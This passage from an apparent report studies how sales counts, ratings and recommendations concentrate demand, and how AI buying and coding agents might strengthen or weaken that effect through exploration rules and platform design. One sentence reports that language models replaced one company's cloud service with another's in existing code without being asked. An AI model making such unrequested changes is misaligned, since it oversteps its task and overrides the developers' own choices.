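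The Reddit result for comments is also less reliable than the one for posts. The program was supposed to assign comments to the three groups with equal probability, but 35,704 received an up-vote, 31,830 a down-vote and 28,952 neither. Chance could not produce this imbalance, so the groups may have differed in more than the extra vote. The groups of posts were almost equal in size. A few posts with very high scores dominate the average, but the effects of both kinds of vote were still significant after Glenski and Weninger removed the top 1 percent.

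These experiments give reason to doubt that ratings will correct the mistakes that sales counts cause. If buyers see a supplier's average rating before they give their own, early ratings can influence later ones. An agent that only records whether a parcel arrived on time should be less open to this influence than one that judges a supplier's service on a scale of one to five.

### A first job for newcomers

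Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, studied the cold start problem on an online marketplace for work by hiring 952 randomly selected workers and publishing either a detailed or a coarse evaluation of each. The hired workers did substantially better at finding later work than those not hired, and detailed evaluations helped more than coarse ones.

A job could help a worker by teaching skills or by creating a record. The comparison between evaluations shows that the record itself mattered, because workers in both groups had done the job and only the published information differed. Public reviews raise the hiring chances and later earnings of workers who perform well, but they keep those who perform badly from getting further work.

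Pallais gave randomly chosen workers a chance to earn a good rating, whereas the researchers on Epinions handed out the rating directly. Part of the later gap in Pallais's experiment therefore came from employers discovering who was good, but equally good workers who weren't chosen remained unknown.

Pallais argues that employers hire too few newcomers because the employer bears the expense of finding out how good a newcomer is, while the information mostly benefits others. Suppose half of all newcomers do work worth $20 per job and the other half do work worth nothing, so a newcomer's work is worth $10 on average. Hiring and supervising anyone takes $12 worth of an employer's time, on top of wages. An employer who cares only about that job won't hire a newcomer, because the employer expects to lose $2 even if the newcomer works for free.

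Now suppose that one job reveals whether a worker is good. Each good worker produces $8 more than the cost of supervision in every later job. Since half of the newcomers are good, the average gain per newcomer hired is $4 if each good worker does just one later job, which already exceeds the initial loss of $2. But the first employer doesn't receive this gain, because other employers can read the public review and compete for the worker, who can then ask for up to $8 more per job. The first hire would happen if newcomers could pay the employer $2 to hire them, which they usually can't. Pallais concluded that, under plausible assumptions, the experiment's benefits to the market exceeded its cost.

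A newcomer can reduce the employer's risk by asking for less money, but many don't. In one sample of 2,332 applications for data-entry jobs, only 17 percent of inexperienced applicants bid below the employer's stated budget. Unrated carriers in the simulated freight market had an easier start, because shippers turned to them when other carriers' trucks were full and prices were rising.

An AI agent that buys for a single firm faces the same problem as Pallais's employers. If it tries an unknown carrier, its client bears the risk, while everyone who reads the review benefits. The incentive may be different for a company that provides agents to many buyers, as Meta does with Muse. If the company pooled what all its agents learned about suppliers, better choices for its other users could offset much of the risk of trying a newcomer.

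### Software that recommends from past purchases

Retailers' software selected products from transaction records long before AI agents did. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports a randomized experiment that measured how such software changed the distribution of sales. The experiment ran for two weeks in August 2013 on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers and covered 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products.

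The retailer showed about a tenth of its visitors a panel headed "People who purchased this item also purchased" on each product page. Another tenth saw a version based on which products people had viewed, and everyone else saw neither. Both panels used collaborative filtering, which measures how similar two products are by how much their buyers or viewers overlap. If many people who buy a certain tent also buy a certain stove, the stove appears on the tent's page. The method uses only these overlaps and no information about the products themselves, so the purchase-based panel cannot recommend a stove that nobody has bought.

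The table compares visitors who saw no panel with those who saw the version based on purchases. A subcategory is a group of products such as speakers or desktop computers.

| | No panel | Panel based on purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Top subcategory's share of purchases | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Top five subcategories' share | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Top quarter of subcategories' share | 81.5% | 84.0% |
| Items per buyer | 2.44 | 2.56 |
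| Subcategories that shared at least one buyer with the top one | 43 | 61 |

Sales became more concentrated with both panels, and more so with the one based on purchases. Lee and Hosanagar controlled for group size by comparing each panel's group with equally large random samples of the visitors who saw no panel, because a small group of buyers leaves more products unsold by chance, which raises the Gini coefficient.

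Lee and Hosanagar also calculated the Gini coefficient separately for the retailer's 16 main categories. Measured across subcategories, it rose significantly in seven categories with the purchase panel and in four with the view panel. The purchase panel raised it from 0.68 to 0.80 in home and pets but had no effect in clothing. Measured across individual products, the coefficient rose significantly in all 16 categories.

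Yet individual buyers did not consistently buy a narrower range, and their film purchases became more varied. Individual purchases can become more varied while total sales concentrate. Suppose four people each buy two films from their own favourite genre, and the four favourites are comedy, action, horror and war. Every genre then has a quarter of sales. Now each person follows a recommendation to replace one purchase with a comedy. Three of the four now buy from two genres instead of one, but comedy's share rises from 25 to 63 percent. Similarly, in the real data, action was the leading film genre among visitors who saw no panel, while comedy led among those who saw the purchase panel, with a share 11 percentage points higher than action's share in the first group.

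The evidence about individual buyers is weak, because only about 1.5 percent of visitors bought anything and most of those bought a single item. Sales of less popular products also rose in the experiment, because the panels increased purchases overall, but sales of popular products rose more. A small supplier is much better off with this outcome than if it lost orders to the leader, but it may still find it harder to match the leader's record of sales and reviews.

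The experiment probably captured only the beginning of the feedback. The software learned from purchases across the whole site, including those from the 60 days before the experiment, and updated its recommendations every three days. During the two weeks, only about one purchase in eight came from visitors who saw the purchase panel, so the panel did not affect most of the sales that shaped the recommendations. If every visitor had seen it for a year, purchases it influenced would have made up much more of the data, and concentration could have grown further.

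Whether recommendations concentrate sales also depends on what they replace. In a large randomized experiment, Spotify recommended podcasts to some users based on their music history and showed others the most popular podcasts in their demographic group. The personalized recommendations made each user's listening less varied but increased variety across all users, the reverse of the result for films at the Canadian retailer. Both results make sense because personalized recommendations spread demand more widely than a bestseller list does, but can still spread it less widely than shoppers do on their own. The effect of AI agents may likewise depend on whether they replace buyers who would have searched widely or buyers who would have taken the first bestseller they saw.

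The retailer's panel also left the decision to a person, who could ignore every suggestion. It often recommended complementary products, such as a tent and a stove, whereas a purchasing agent mostly chooses between suppliers of the same thing. An extra order for the recommended stove doesn't necessarily reduce another supplier's sales, but when an agent gives a shipment to one carrier, no other carrier can have it.

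### From a causal push to a divided market

The donors, voters, employers and shoppers in these experiments were people, so the sizes of the effects do not carry over to AI agents. A marketplace could still use the same design with agents, by giving randomly chosen new suppliers a first order and counting the orders they later receive from agents. Unlike the single-agent tests, this would cover the whole sequence of search, ranking and purchase.

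Such an experiment can exaggerate the gain when suppliers compete for the same orders. Suppose A and B would each get 50 orders, and a gift to A moves ten of them from B to A. A then has 60 orders, which is 50 percent more than B's 40 but only 20 percent more than the 50 it would have had without the gift. This is a minor problem on Kickstarter, where a few hundred projects in an experiment compete with many others, but a serious one on a freight route with three carriers. For the same reason, giving every supplier a first order would not help all of them as much as the experiment suggests.

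An average effect is also a poor guide to how unequal a market will become. Suppose suppliers get 100 orders each without a gift and 125 on average with one. That average could mean that every supplier with a gift gets 125, or that 39 out of 40 still get 100 while one gets 1,100. A small accident occasionally creates a runaway leader in the second case but not in the first. Readers can distinguish the two only if researchers publish the whole distribution of outcomes, as Glenski and Weninger partly did when they reported the chance of reaching 2,000 points.

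Even the full distribution would not show how much the outcome would differ if the market were rerun. A field experiment adds one chance event to a single history, whereas a rerun would change all the chance events, including who arrives first, which parcel is late and which supplier is out of stock. Together, these changes could have a far larger effect than one vote or donation. Their effects could also fade if, as van de Rijt argues, buyers keep moving back toward the better option. Watts told Yong that the websites in the 2014 study were "rather simple and special" compared with the systems that matter most, such as careers and financial markets.

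A large marketplace could measure this divergence by copying the Music Lab's design. It would divide its buyers at random into groups, show each group only its own sales counts and ratings for new suppliers, and compare those suppliers' shares after some months. Limited stock would complicate the comparison, since one group's orders could fill a carrier and leave no room for the other groups. The design would work best for software and other products that never run out.

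## Records of real sales, ratings and installations

Researchers who can't hand out gifts or divide a marketplace's buyers into groups have to use records of ordinary trade. These records nearly always show that suppliers who sell well one month also sell well the next. Cumulative advantage would produce this pattern, but the pattern would also appear if no buyer ever looked at a supplier's track record.

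Suppose 1,000 sellers trade on a site that displays no counts or ratings. Half are good and have a busy month 80 percent of the time, and half are weak and have one 20 percent of the time. In the first month, 400 good sellers and 100 weak ones are busy. Of these 500, 320 good sellers and 20 weak ones are busy again in the second month, which is 68 percent. Among the 500 sellers with a quiet first month, the figure is 32 percent. Early success seems to double a seller's chances of a busy second month, but the whole difference arises because more of the sellers who were busy in the first month were good.

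Suppose instead that all 1,000 sellers are equally good, a coin toss decides who is busy in the first month, and the site then displays each seller's sales. If buyers' responses to that display make 68 percent of the busy sellers and 32 percent of the quiet ones busy in the second month, the two sites have the same sales figures. A longer history may not distinguish them, as the Pólya urn showed. Adjusting for price and delivery time helps only if buyers judge sellers by nothing else, but they may also notice a blurred photograph or a rude reply.

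Researchers can avoid this problem by finding a change in a supplier's record that doesn't come from a change in the supplier. Some platforms round their ratings, so two nearly identical suppliers can display different scores. Researchers can also compare one seller's sales before and after its record changes. This controls for anything about the seller that stays the same, but not for other things that change at the same time.

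### Restaurants on either side of a half-star

The review website Yelp rounded each restaurant's average rating to the nearest half-star. An average of 3.74 appeared as 3.5 stars and 3.76 as 4 stars, although the diners had been almost equally satisfied. The economists Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder used this rounding to study 328 restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area with a total of 148,000 reviews.

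*Economists find Yelp significant to restaurants* (Yang, 2012) reports that moving from 3 to 3.5 displayed stars raised a restaurant's chance of selling out at peak times from 13 to 34 percent. Moving from 3.5 to 4 stars added another 19 percentage points. The study's abstract, quoted in HuffPost (2012), gives the average effect of a half-star as 19 percentage points, or 49 percent.

The comparison would be invalid if owners used fake reviews to lift their ratings above the threshold. A restaurant with 450 reviews, about the average in this study, needs only four fake five-star reviews to get from 3.74 to just above 3.75. The restaurants above the threshold might then be the ones with the most determined owners. Anderson and Magruder looked for signs of such manipulation and found none that could explain the jump.

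The extra half-star had no statistically significant effect on restaurants that also appeared in popular guidebooks or newspaper rankings, and a larger-than-average effect on the rest. Popularity signals likewise seemed to matter less to AI agents in the freight market, where the agents had other information, than in the song experiment.

*Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* used the same rounding to study restaurants' revenue and found that a whole extra star raised it by 5 to 9 percent. This effect is smaller than the effect on sell-outs, probably because a few extra bookings can fill a nearly full dining room. The effect was confined to independent restaurants. Chains lost market share as Yelp spread, though other things may have changed over the same period. Diners who know nothing about a town's restaurants may choose a chain because its name is familiar, and reviews give them a reason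 to try somewhere else. A public record can therefore weaken an established leader if it gives buyers information about rivals that they could not otherwise get.

These studies show only that a better record brings more customers. Cumulative advantage also requires the extra customers to improve the record. Extra customers raise a sales count but not necessarily an average rating, since a crowded restaurant may have slower service and get worse reviews.

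The jump at the threshold also depends on buyers reading the rounded ratings. An AI agent that received the exact averages would see a difference of 0.02 stars and might ignore it. But if a platform showed agents only rounded ratings, researchers could use the same method to measure how strongly agents' bookings respond to them.

### A seller's first complaint

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed individual sellers on eBay. Sellers' weekly sales grew by 5 percent per week before their first negative feedback and shrank by 8 percent per week after it. After ten weeks at these rates, a seller with negative feedback would have about a quarter of the weekly sales it would otherwise have had.

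Later complaints did much less damage than the first. On Kickstarter, too, the first donation mattered more than the next three. Having even one success or failure on record seems to matter a great deal.

Later complaints also arrived 25 percent faster than the first. Perhaps buyers complain more readily once somebody else has, or perhaps the seller's service had become worse. If service had declined, some of the lost sales may be due to the decline and not to the complaint on the seller's record. A decline is plausible, because Cabral and Hortacsu found that sellers who were about to leave eBay received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. Following one seller over time cannot rule out a decline, so this evidence is weaker than that from Yelp's rounding.

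Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave. Anyone who studies only the sellers still trading will therefore miss some that an early complaint drove out, and will tend to underestimate how much early bad luck can hurt a seller.

### A bestseller list with mistakes

The *New York Times* bestseller list allowed both kinds of comparison because it was slow and sometimes wrong. The newspaper estimated national sales from a survey of nearly 4,000 bookstores and printed its ranking three weeks late. *Bestseller Lists and Product Variety* (Sorensen, 2006) compared the list with checkout data on more than 1,200 hardcover novels from 2001 and 2002. In 182 cases, the list left out a novel that had outsold the one in fifteenth place, the last on the list.

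Most of these were narrow misses, so Sorensen compared 44 books that entered the list in the bottom three places with 75 that should have entered there but were omitted. Sales fell that week by 7.6 percent for the listed books and 22.7 percent for the omitted ones. Most novels sell best in their first month, so even a bestseller's sales usually decline. Being listed seems to have raised sales by about 19 percent, but chance alone would produce a gap this large in the listed books' favour about 8 percent of the time.

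Sorensen also followed each book from week to week and found that it kept 8.7 percentage points more of its previous week's sales in the week it first appeared on the list. Later weeks on the list had no detectable effect, and neither did dropping off it. Stores discount books and display them prominently for as long as they stay on the list, so an effect from either practice should have lasted longer. The brief effect fits better with readers learning that a book was popular.

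Such news matters most for unknown authors. Well-established authors gained nothing, while eleven first-time novelists kept an average of 35 percentage points more of their previous week's sales. Suppose a first novel normally loses 30 percent of its sales each week and enters the list in its fourth week, the earliest the delay allows. By Sorensen's model, it then sells 50 percent more copies in that week and every later one than it would have sold unlisted. Over its first year, however, it sells only about 17 percent more, because two thirds of its copies would normally sell before the fourth week. (Sorensen gives 57 percent for this case, but that is the gain divided by first-week sales alone.)

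Gains of this size cannot explain how unequal book sales were. Of 1,217 novels, 12 accounted for a quarter of all sales in the first six months after publication, and 43 accounted for half. Many top sellers were by authors such as John Grisham, whose readers did not need a bestseller list to find their books. These authors may have gained those readers through earlier bestsellers, so cumulative advantage could still have built up over their careers in a way that a week-to-week comparison would not detect.

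The list does not appear to have taken sales from other books. Sorensen's indirect evidence suggests that it increased sales of unlisted novels in similar genres, if it affected them at all.

### When nearly everyone has five stars

Ratings are less useful for telling suppliers apart when nearly every rating is excellent. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found in *Reputation Inflation* that buyers' ratings of sellers had become much more positive over time in five online marketplaces. In one labour marketplace, the share of workers with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33 to 85 percent in six years.

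Ratings may have risen because workers improved or because buyers became more generous. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier version of the study, attributed at least 35 to 45 percent of the rise on one marketplace to lower standards. The explanation is that a bad rating hurts the worker, which makes giving one unpleasant or harmful for the buyer. As buyers avoid giving bad ratings, four stars comes to look bad, and buyers then avoid giving that too. In support of this explanation, buyers gave candid ratings while these were private, but the ratings began to rise once the platform made them public.

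Suppose an agent has 20 candidates for a job. If a third of them have perfect ratings, the rating narrows the choice to about seven. If 85 percent do, it still leaves 17, and the agent must choose among them by something else, such as price or the number of completed jobs. Inflated ratings therefore leave sales counts to do more of the sorting. They also make a single complaint more damaging to a newcomer, because an average of 4.8 that once looked good now puts the newcomer behind most rivals. Both effects follow from the arithmetic, but it would take a further study to show how much they change agents' choices. (Platforms can also redesign their ratings, at some cost.)

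### Downloads of agent tools

Public records of AI agents' choices are much less informative than the records from Yelp or eBay. The totals from Stripe and Forter show how many orders agents place, but not how those orders are divided among competing suppliers. Data on the software tools that agents use at least identify the supplier.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Developers bundle them into packages called servers, such as one that lets an agent control a web browser or one that gives it access to a calendar.

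Stein obtained monthly download counts for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, from the two main registries for JavaScript and Python packages.

| Share of downloads | JavaScript registry (NPM) | Python registry (PyPI) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent of servers (13 in each registry) | 79.3% | 42.9% |
| Top 10 percent of servers | 93.1% | 74.5% |

Servers in the top 1 percent averaged about 380 times as many downloads as other servers on NPM, and about 74 times as many on PyPI. At least three factors besides cumulative advantage could explain much of this inequality.

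Many of these servers don't compete with one another. A tool that controls a browser is useful for thousands of tasks, while one for trading through a particular broker is useful to few people. General-purpose tools made up 14 percent of the tools but 45 percent of the downloads, when each server's downloads are credited to all of its tools. Some companies also started with an advantage. Registered companies such as Microsoft and Stripe published about 5 percent of the tools, but their servers received 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Their products may be better, or users may have already known their names.

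Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. A registry counts installations, so an agent that installs a server once and calls it 10,000 times adds one download, while a firm that sets up a new virtual machine every hour can add one each time. The figures exclude remote servers, copies from private mirrors, and connectors built into chatbots. Stein warns that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. They also don't record whether a person or an agent chose the server, and not every download is an agent's choice.

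Total downloads rose from 0.08 million to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026, so fast that old downloads hardly matter. A server that led at the start could stay ahead only by continuing to attract new users. Monthly figures could show whether the early leaders did so, and whether downloads jumped when a server joined a popular list of recommended tools, but Stein's published totals show neither.

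Agents are quickly gaining the means to buy things. In the same catalogue, the number of MCP servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But some of these servers may never have made a payment, and the count does not show which suppliers agents would pay.

### Coding assistants and popular languages

AI coding assistants regularly choose programming languages and libraries (packages of ready-made code). *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that language models tend to recommend established, widely used libraries that need little maintenance. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites results from Twist and colleagues, who found that models chose Python for 58 percent of tasks where speed was critical, although a language such as Rust may have been better. The models also used the mathematics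 library NumPy in up to 48 percent of their answers, even when other libraries may have been more suitable.

A preference for established libraries is often sensible, because widely used code has usually had more testing. It can also be a preference that models share because of their training. The models did not always choose the more popular tool, since they preferred pnpm to npm. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) reports that an earlier study of cloud services found models replacing one company's service with another's in existing code without being asked. Such bias can move customers between suppliers regardless of either supplier's record.

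Gu and colleagues tested whether models are also better at using popular programming languages. They asked five models to solve 3,011 programming puzzles in each of nine languages and submitted the resulting 135,495 programs to the puzzle website's automatic judge. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that two of the models solved on the first attempt.

| Language | Popularity rank, June 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
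|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | 80 | 68 |
| C++ | 2 | 79 | 69 |
| C | 3 | 68 | 59 |
| Java | 4 | 79 | 69 |
| JavaScript | 6 | 76 | 64 |
| Go | 7 | 77 | 50 |
| Rust | 13 | 71 | 52 |
| Erlang | 46 | 24 | 1 |
| Racket | unranked | 21 | 17 |

Scores are far higher in the top seven languages than in the last two, but they do not fall steadily with popularity. DeepSeek-V3 solved more puzzles in Go and Rust than in the more popular C. Erlang and Racket also differ from the other languages in style, so rarity may not be the only reason for their low scores.

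Part of the gap may also come from the test itself. Two of the five models failed every Erlang puzzle, and nearly all of these programs failed to compile, or translate into a form the computer could run. Even in C++ and Java, a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs failed to compile. So many failures suggest that the models often left out something the judge required, or that the researchers' script damaged the code when it removed comments and explanations.

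In a second experiment, closer to everyday programming, assistants built 17 applications, such as a library management system, with each of six combinations of frameworks. Frameworks are packages that provide an application's basic structure. The researchers wrote no code and only passed error messages back to the assistant. Popular combinations such as React with Express usually worked within three attempts, while SolidJS with Actix often needed more than five or never worked. Gu and colleagues call this an "AI productivity tax" on niche technologies. They acknowledge that their results do not separate any effect of AI from the advantages that popular technologies already had.

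*Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) cites reports that models sometimes write poor code even for popular libraries, for example by calling functions that the library's developers have since replaced. A library with a long history leaves a lot of outdated code for models to learn from. The study tested six models on 170 libraries and often found that models were better at using one library than a direct competitor. For more than 10 percent of competing pairs, the size of the difference varied significantly between models, so a library's advantage can depend on which model a developer uses.

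### From popular code to the next model

These findings suggest how the slow feedback through training data could work for software. More public code uses a popular library, so models learn to use that library better. Developers and coding agents then choose it more often and publish more code that uses it, and later models learn from that code.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 percent of existing public code uses library A and 40 percent uses its equally good rival B. Assistants trained on this code write half of all new code and choose A 80 percent of the time. People write the other half and still choose A 60 percent of the time. A's share of new code is then 70 percent. If the next model learns from equal amounts of old and new code, A's share of its training data rises from 60 to 65 percent. The share grows only because assistants choose A more often than it appears in their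 training data. If they chose A exactly 60 percent of the time, its share would stay at 60 percent, and if they chose it less often, its lead would shrink.

Researchers have evidence on each link in this loop, but not on the loop as a whole.

| Link | What the evidence shows | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| More public code makes models better at using a technology | Models do much worse in Erlang and Racket than in popular languages | The amount of code causes the gap |
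| Better performance leads to more use | Models tend to recommend well-established libraries | Developers or agents choose them because models handle them better |
| More use leads to more public code | AI tools left traces in 62 percent of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6 percent in January 2025 | This code shifts further toward libraries that were already popular |
| More public code strengthens the next model's preference | Training a small model on text saturated with one service made it favour that service's provider | An ordinary lead in popularity has a similar effect |

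The figures on AI assistance come from Stein, who searched each server's development history for signs of a coding agent. Claude Code accounted for 69 percent of the servers with such signs. If Claude Code tends to choose a certain library, much of the public code for agent tools could end up using that library, and later models from any company may be trained on that code.

Several things could also break the loop. Developers can filter their training data or train models on problems whose solutions a computer can check, so a model's skill with a library need not depend on how much public code uses it. An agent can also read a new library's documentation before using it. Assistants may even make switching easier, because they can rewrite a program for a different library much faster than a person can.

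None of these studies of coding assistants or agent tools includes an accident like Yelp's rounding or the omissions from the bestseller list, so they cannot separate feedback from quality or from a shared preference. A model's training cutoff might provide one. Researchers could compare how often agents choose similar libraries released shortly before and shortly after the cutoff. If the earlier libraries had a clear advantage that disappeared with the next model, trained on data covering both groups, training data would be the likely cause. If the advantage persisted, that would be much better evidence of cumulative advantage than any download total.

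## Design choices that reduce the effect, and what they cost

A designer can interrupt the feedback between a supplier's record and its next order by changing how agents choose, changing what the platform displays and ranks, or helping untested suppliers get their first results. Most support for these remedies comes from theorems and simulations. The few field trials involved people watching videos or hiring workers, not AI agents buying from suppliers.

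### Rules that make an agent explore

Greedy selection goes wrong because the agent never returns to a supplier it has dropped. Exploration corrects this, though it has a downside, by having the agent deliberately choose less-tried suppliers to learn how good they are.

The simplest version is epsilon-greedy selection. The agent picks a supplier at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks the one with the best record. With two suppliers and ε = 0.1, one order in 20 goes to whichever supplier looks worse. An unlucky newcomer keeps getting chances, but the market has to place about 1,900 orders before the newcomer has received 96. If the two suppliers deliver on time in 60 and 50 percent of cases, the random choices cause five extra late deliveries per 1,000 orders, even long after everybody knows which supplier is better.

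Upper confidence bound (UCB) selection directs exploration toward suppliers with short records. The agent computes a score for each supplier and picks the highest:

score = s/n + c√(ln t / n)

Here s is the supplier's number of successes in n orders, t is the total number of orders with all suppliers, and c sets the strength of exploration. Suppose an established supplier has succeeded in 45 of 90 orders and a newcomer in 4 of 10. With c = 1, the established supplier scores 0.50 + 0.23 = 0.73 and the newcomer scores 0.40 + 0.68 = 1.08. The newcomer gets the next order despite its worse record. Its bonus shrinks with each order it receives. If the agent stops using the newcomer, the bonus slowly grows again with ln t, so the agent eventually tries it again.

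Thompson sampling explores at random, but less often as the evidence against a supplier grows. For each supplier, the agent draws a success rate from a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1, where s and f are the supplier's numbers of successes and failures, and then picks the supplier with the highest draw. In the greedy-learning model, the newcomer's rival is known to deliver half of its orders on time, and greedy buyers drop the newcomer forever if its first order fails. Under Thompson sampling, the newcomer still gets the next order with probability 1/4, because a quarter of its distribution lies above one half. If the second order fails too, the probability falls to 1/8.

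In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved that, with c = √2, the expected number of orders going to the worse supplier grows only with the logarithm of the total number of orders. Later work proved the same for Thompson sampling. These theorems assume that success rates stay fixed and that the agent learns each outcome before its next choice.

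In a real market, a thousand agents may read the same record at the same moment. With UCB, they would all compute the same scores and pick the same newcomer, which might get more orders than it could handle. With Thompson sampling, only about 250 of them would pick a newcomer that had failed once.

### Credit in advance

A designer can also keep greedy selection and start every newcomer with k imaginary successes. In the greedy-learning model, buyers then drop the newcomer only when its failures outnumber its real successes by k + 1. For a newcomer that succeeds 60 percent of the time, the chance of being dropped falls from 2/3 to (2/3)^(k+1).

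The credit reduces on-time deliveries when the newcomer is worse than its rival. If the newcomer's true success rate p is below one half, buyers drop it after (k + 1)/(1 − 2p) orders on average. Each of these orders yields an average of ½ − p fewer on-time deliveries than an order from the established supplier. The expected total loss is (k + 1)/2 on-time deliveries, whatever the value of p, because buyers drop a very bad newcomer sooner than a slightly bad one.

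| Successes credited, k | Chance of dropping a 60 percent newcomer | Average orders for a 40 percent newcomer | Extra late deliveries from any worse newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 44% | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 13% | 25 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 2% | 50 | 5 |

Over 1,000 orders, raising the credit from zero to four produces about 53 more on-time deliveries if the newcomer delivers on time 60 percent of the time, and two more late ones if it is worse than its rival. The credit therefore increases on-time deliveries on average even if only one newcomer in 25 is that good. The benefit is much smaller for a single firm that will place only 20 more orders.

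The right amount of credit depends on the competition. A newcomer with k credited successes and no orders has an estimated success rate of (k + 1)/(k + 2). If its rival delivers on time 90 percent of the time, the newcomer needs eight credited successes to get even one order, and a single late delivery would then end its trial.

A trial of fixed length is more accurate but can cause far more late deliveries. After n orders, the standard error of an observed rate near 0.6 is √(0.24/n). For the gap between 0.6 and 0.5 to equal two standard errors, n must be 96. If the newcomer delivers 40 percent of orders on time, these 96 orders cause 9.6 extra late deliveries, and if it delivers 20 percent on time, they cause 28.8. A credit of four limits the extra late deliveries to 2.5 in both cases.

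If a platform keeps whichever supplier looks better after 96 orders, it will keep a newcomer whose true rate is 60 percent about 97 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent under the credit of four. The platform should not require a difference of the full two standard errors, because the same newcomer would meet that requirement only about half the time.

### Asking a language model to explore

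Asking AI agents to explore would be the simplest approach, but agents in Choi and colleagues' test often committed early to one of two peers despite such a prompt. The prompt listed how each peer had done on earlier arithmetic questions and pointed out that a peer with very few attempts might be underexplored. The small model Qwen2.5-7B often stayed with a peer that was right 10 percent of the time, even though the other was right half the time. GPT-5 explored more than Qwen and GPT-4, but it also often settled almost completely on one peer.

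In a follow-up with Qwen, the peers succeeded with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The researchers counted a run as locked in on the worse peer if that peer received most of the last ten questions. Regret is the number of successes lost by choosing the worse peer.

| Method of choosing | Runs locked in on the worse peer | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that mentions exploration | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| Prompt that also contains the UCB formula | 23.3% | 13.5 |
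| A program computes the UCB scores and the model chooses | 0.0% | 9.9 |
| A program chooses by UCB | 0.0% | 9.8 |

With the prompt alone, the model did no better than if it had tossed a coin at the start and stuck with the result. The formula helped, but the model could not apply it reliably until a program did the arithmetic. This suggests an easy fix, since any purchasing agent that can call a calculator can use computed scores. Even UCB sent about 49 questions to the worse peer, based on its regret of 9.8 and a loss of 0.2 successes for each of those questions.

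Choi and colleagues then built a more elaborate method, Multi-Agent Contextual Exploration (MACE), for groups of agents that consult one another. It scores each possible consultation as

θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The vector x describes the consultation, including how much the peer's answer differs from the agent's own and how well the peer has done before. The weights θ are estimates of how much each feature helps. The matrix A summarizes past consultations, so the square root is large for kinds of consultation the agent has rarely tried. As in UCB, α sets how strongly the agent explores.

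The main test used ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B and questions that require two pieces of evidence. Each copy received one of ten passages, only two of them relevant, and could consult one peer in each of five rounds. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct final answers. In the second column, MACE used its learned weights without updating them, and in the third it applied those weights to a harder set of questions.

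| Method of choosing a peer | While learning | After learning | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 31 | 27 | 18 |
| Random | 27 | 24 | 16 |
| Always the same neighbour | 27 | 25 | 16 |
| Prompt to balance exploration | 23 | 24 | 12 |

Prompted agents did worse than random choice in two of the three comparisons and about equally well in the other. But the experiment is weaker evidence about suppliers than these figures suggest. The researchers redistributed the passages for every question, so no peer was a better choice in the long run. MACE's advantage must have come mostly from recognizing which answers were worth reading, not from finding a good partner and staying with it. MACE also learned from rewards based on the correct answers, while a buyer often has no such reliable measure of how an order turned out.

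A second experiment used four different models and is closer to a market because some peers really were stronger than others. When prompted to explore, GPT-5 consulted the much weaker Qwen model in 294 of 297 interactions.

Choi and colleagues also prove that, in a case they construct, greedy selection loses a fixed amount per choice on average, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of choices T. They show that MACE's expected regret grows no faster than √T log T if the expected reward is a linear function of the features in x, but real suppliers may not satisfy that condition.

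### Hiding and delaying the counts

Platforms can weaken the feedback loop without changing anyone's agent, for example by hiding sales counts. The Music Lab experiment and its version with AI agents support this, but some of the feedback remains if the platform still ranks suppliers by sales.

Hiding counts can make buyers worse off too. Abeliuk and colleagues modeled the Music Lab with a platform that knows how good each product is and orders its list to maximize expected sales at every step. They proved that, in this model, showing the counts always produces more expected purchases than any ranking without them. The counts accumulate mainly on products that people like once they try them, so later visitors waste fewer tries.

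A platform can delay showing sales counts so that the first buyers don't influence one another. In the cascade model, where each buyer's private hint is right 60 percent of the time, the crowd settles on the better supplier in 63 percent of cases. If the platform hides all sales until 25 buyers have chosen, their choices reveal 25 separate hints, and the majority is right about 85 percent of the time. Each early buyer gives up at most the three percentage points of accuracy they would have gained from watching the crowd, which adds up to less than one extra mistake, on average, among the 25.

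Most of this gain would disappear if the buyers were copies of one model, because their hints would hardly differ.

Delaying ratings is riskier than delaying sales counts, because ratings also protect buyers. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market of AI buyers and sellers where nobody can see ratings in the first rounds, so buyers can't tell dishonest sellers from honest ones.

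Other displays give buyers a reason to choose different suppliers. In the simulated freight market, showing each carrier's remaining capacity had the clearest effect of any change, but this does not help with products that never run out.

### Ratings with a prior

A platform can soften the effect of a few early reviews by mixing them with a typical score:

displayed rating = (m × typical score + sum of ratings) / (m + number of ratings)

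The weight m acts like m imaginary reviews at the typical score. Suppose the typical score is 4.5 and m is 20. Two suppliers with ten reviews each and averages of 4.6 and 4.2, a gap that one bad order can create, would then be shown with scores of 4.53 and 4.40. According to the formula fitted to the mock shop, the smaller gap cuts the odds of a purchase from the lower-rated supplier by 48 percent instead of 86 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, and by 67 percent instead of 96 percent with GPT-4.1.

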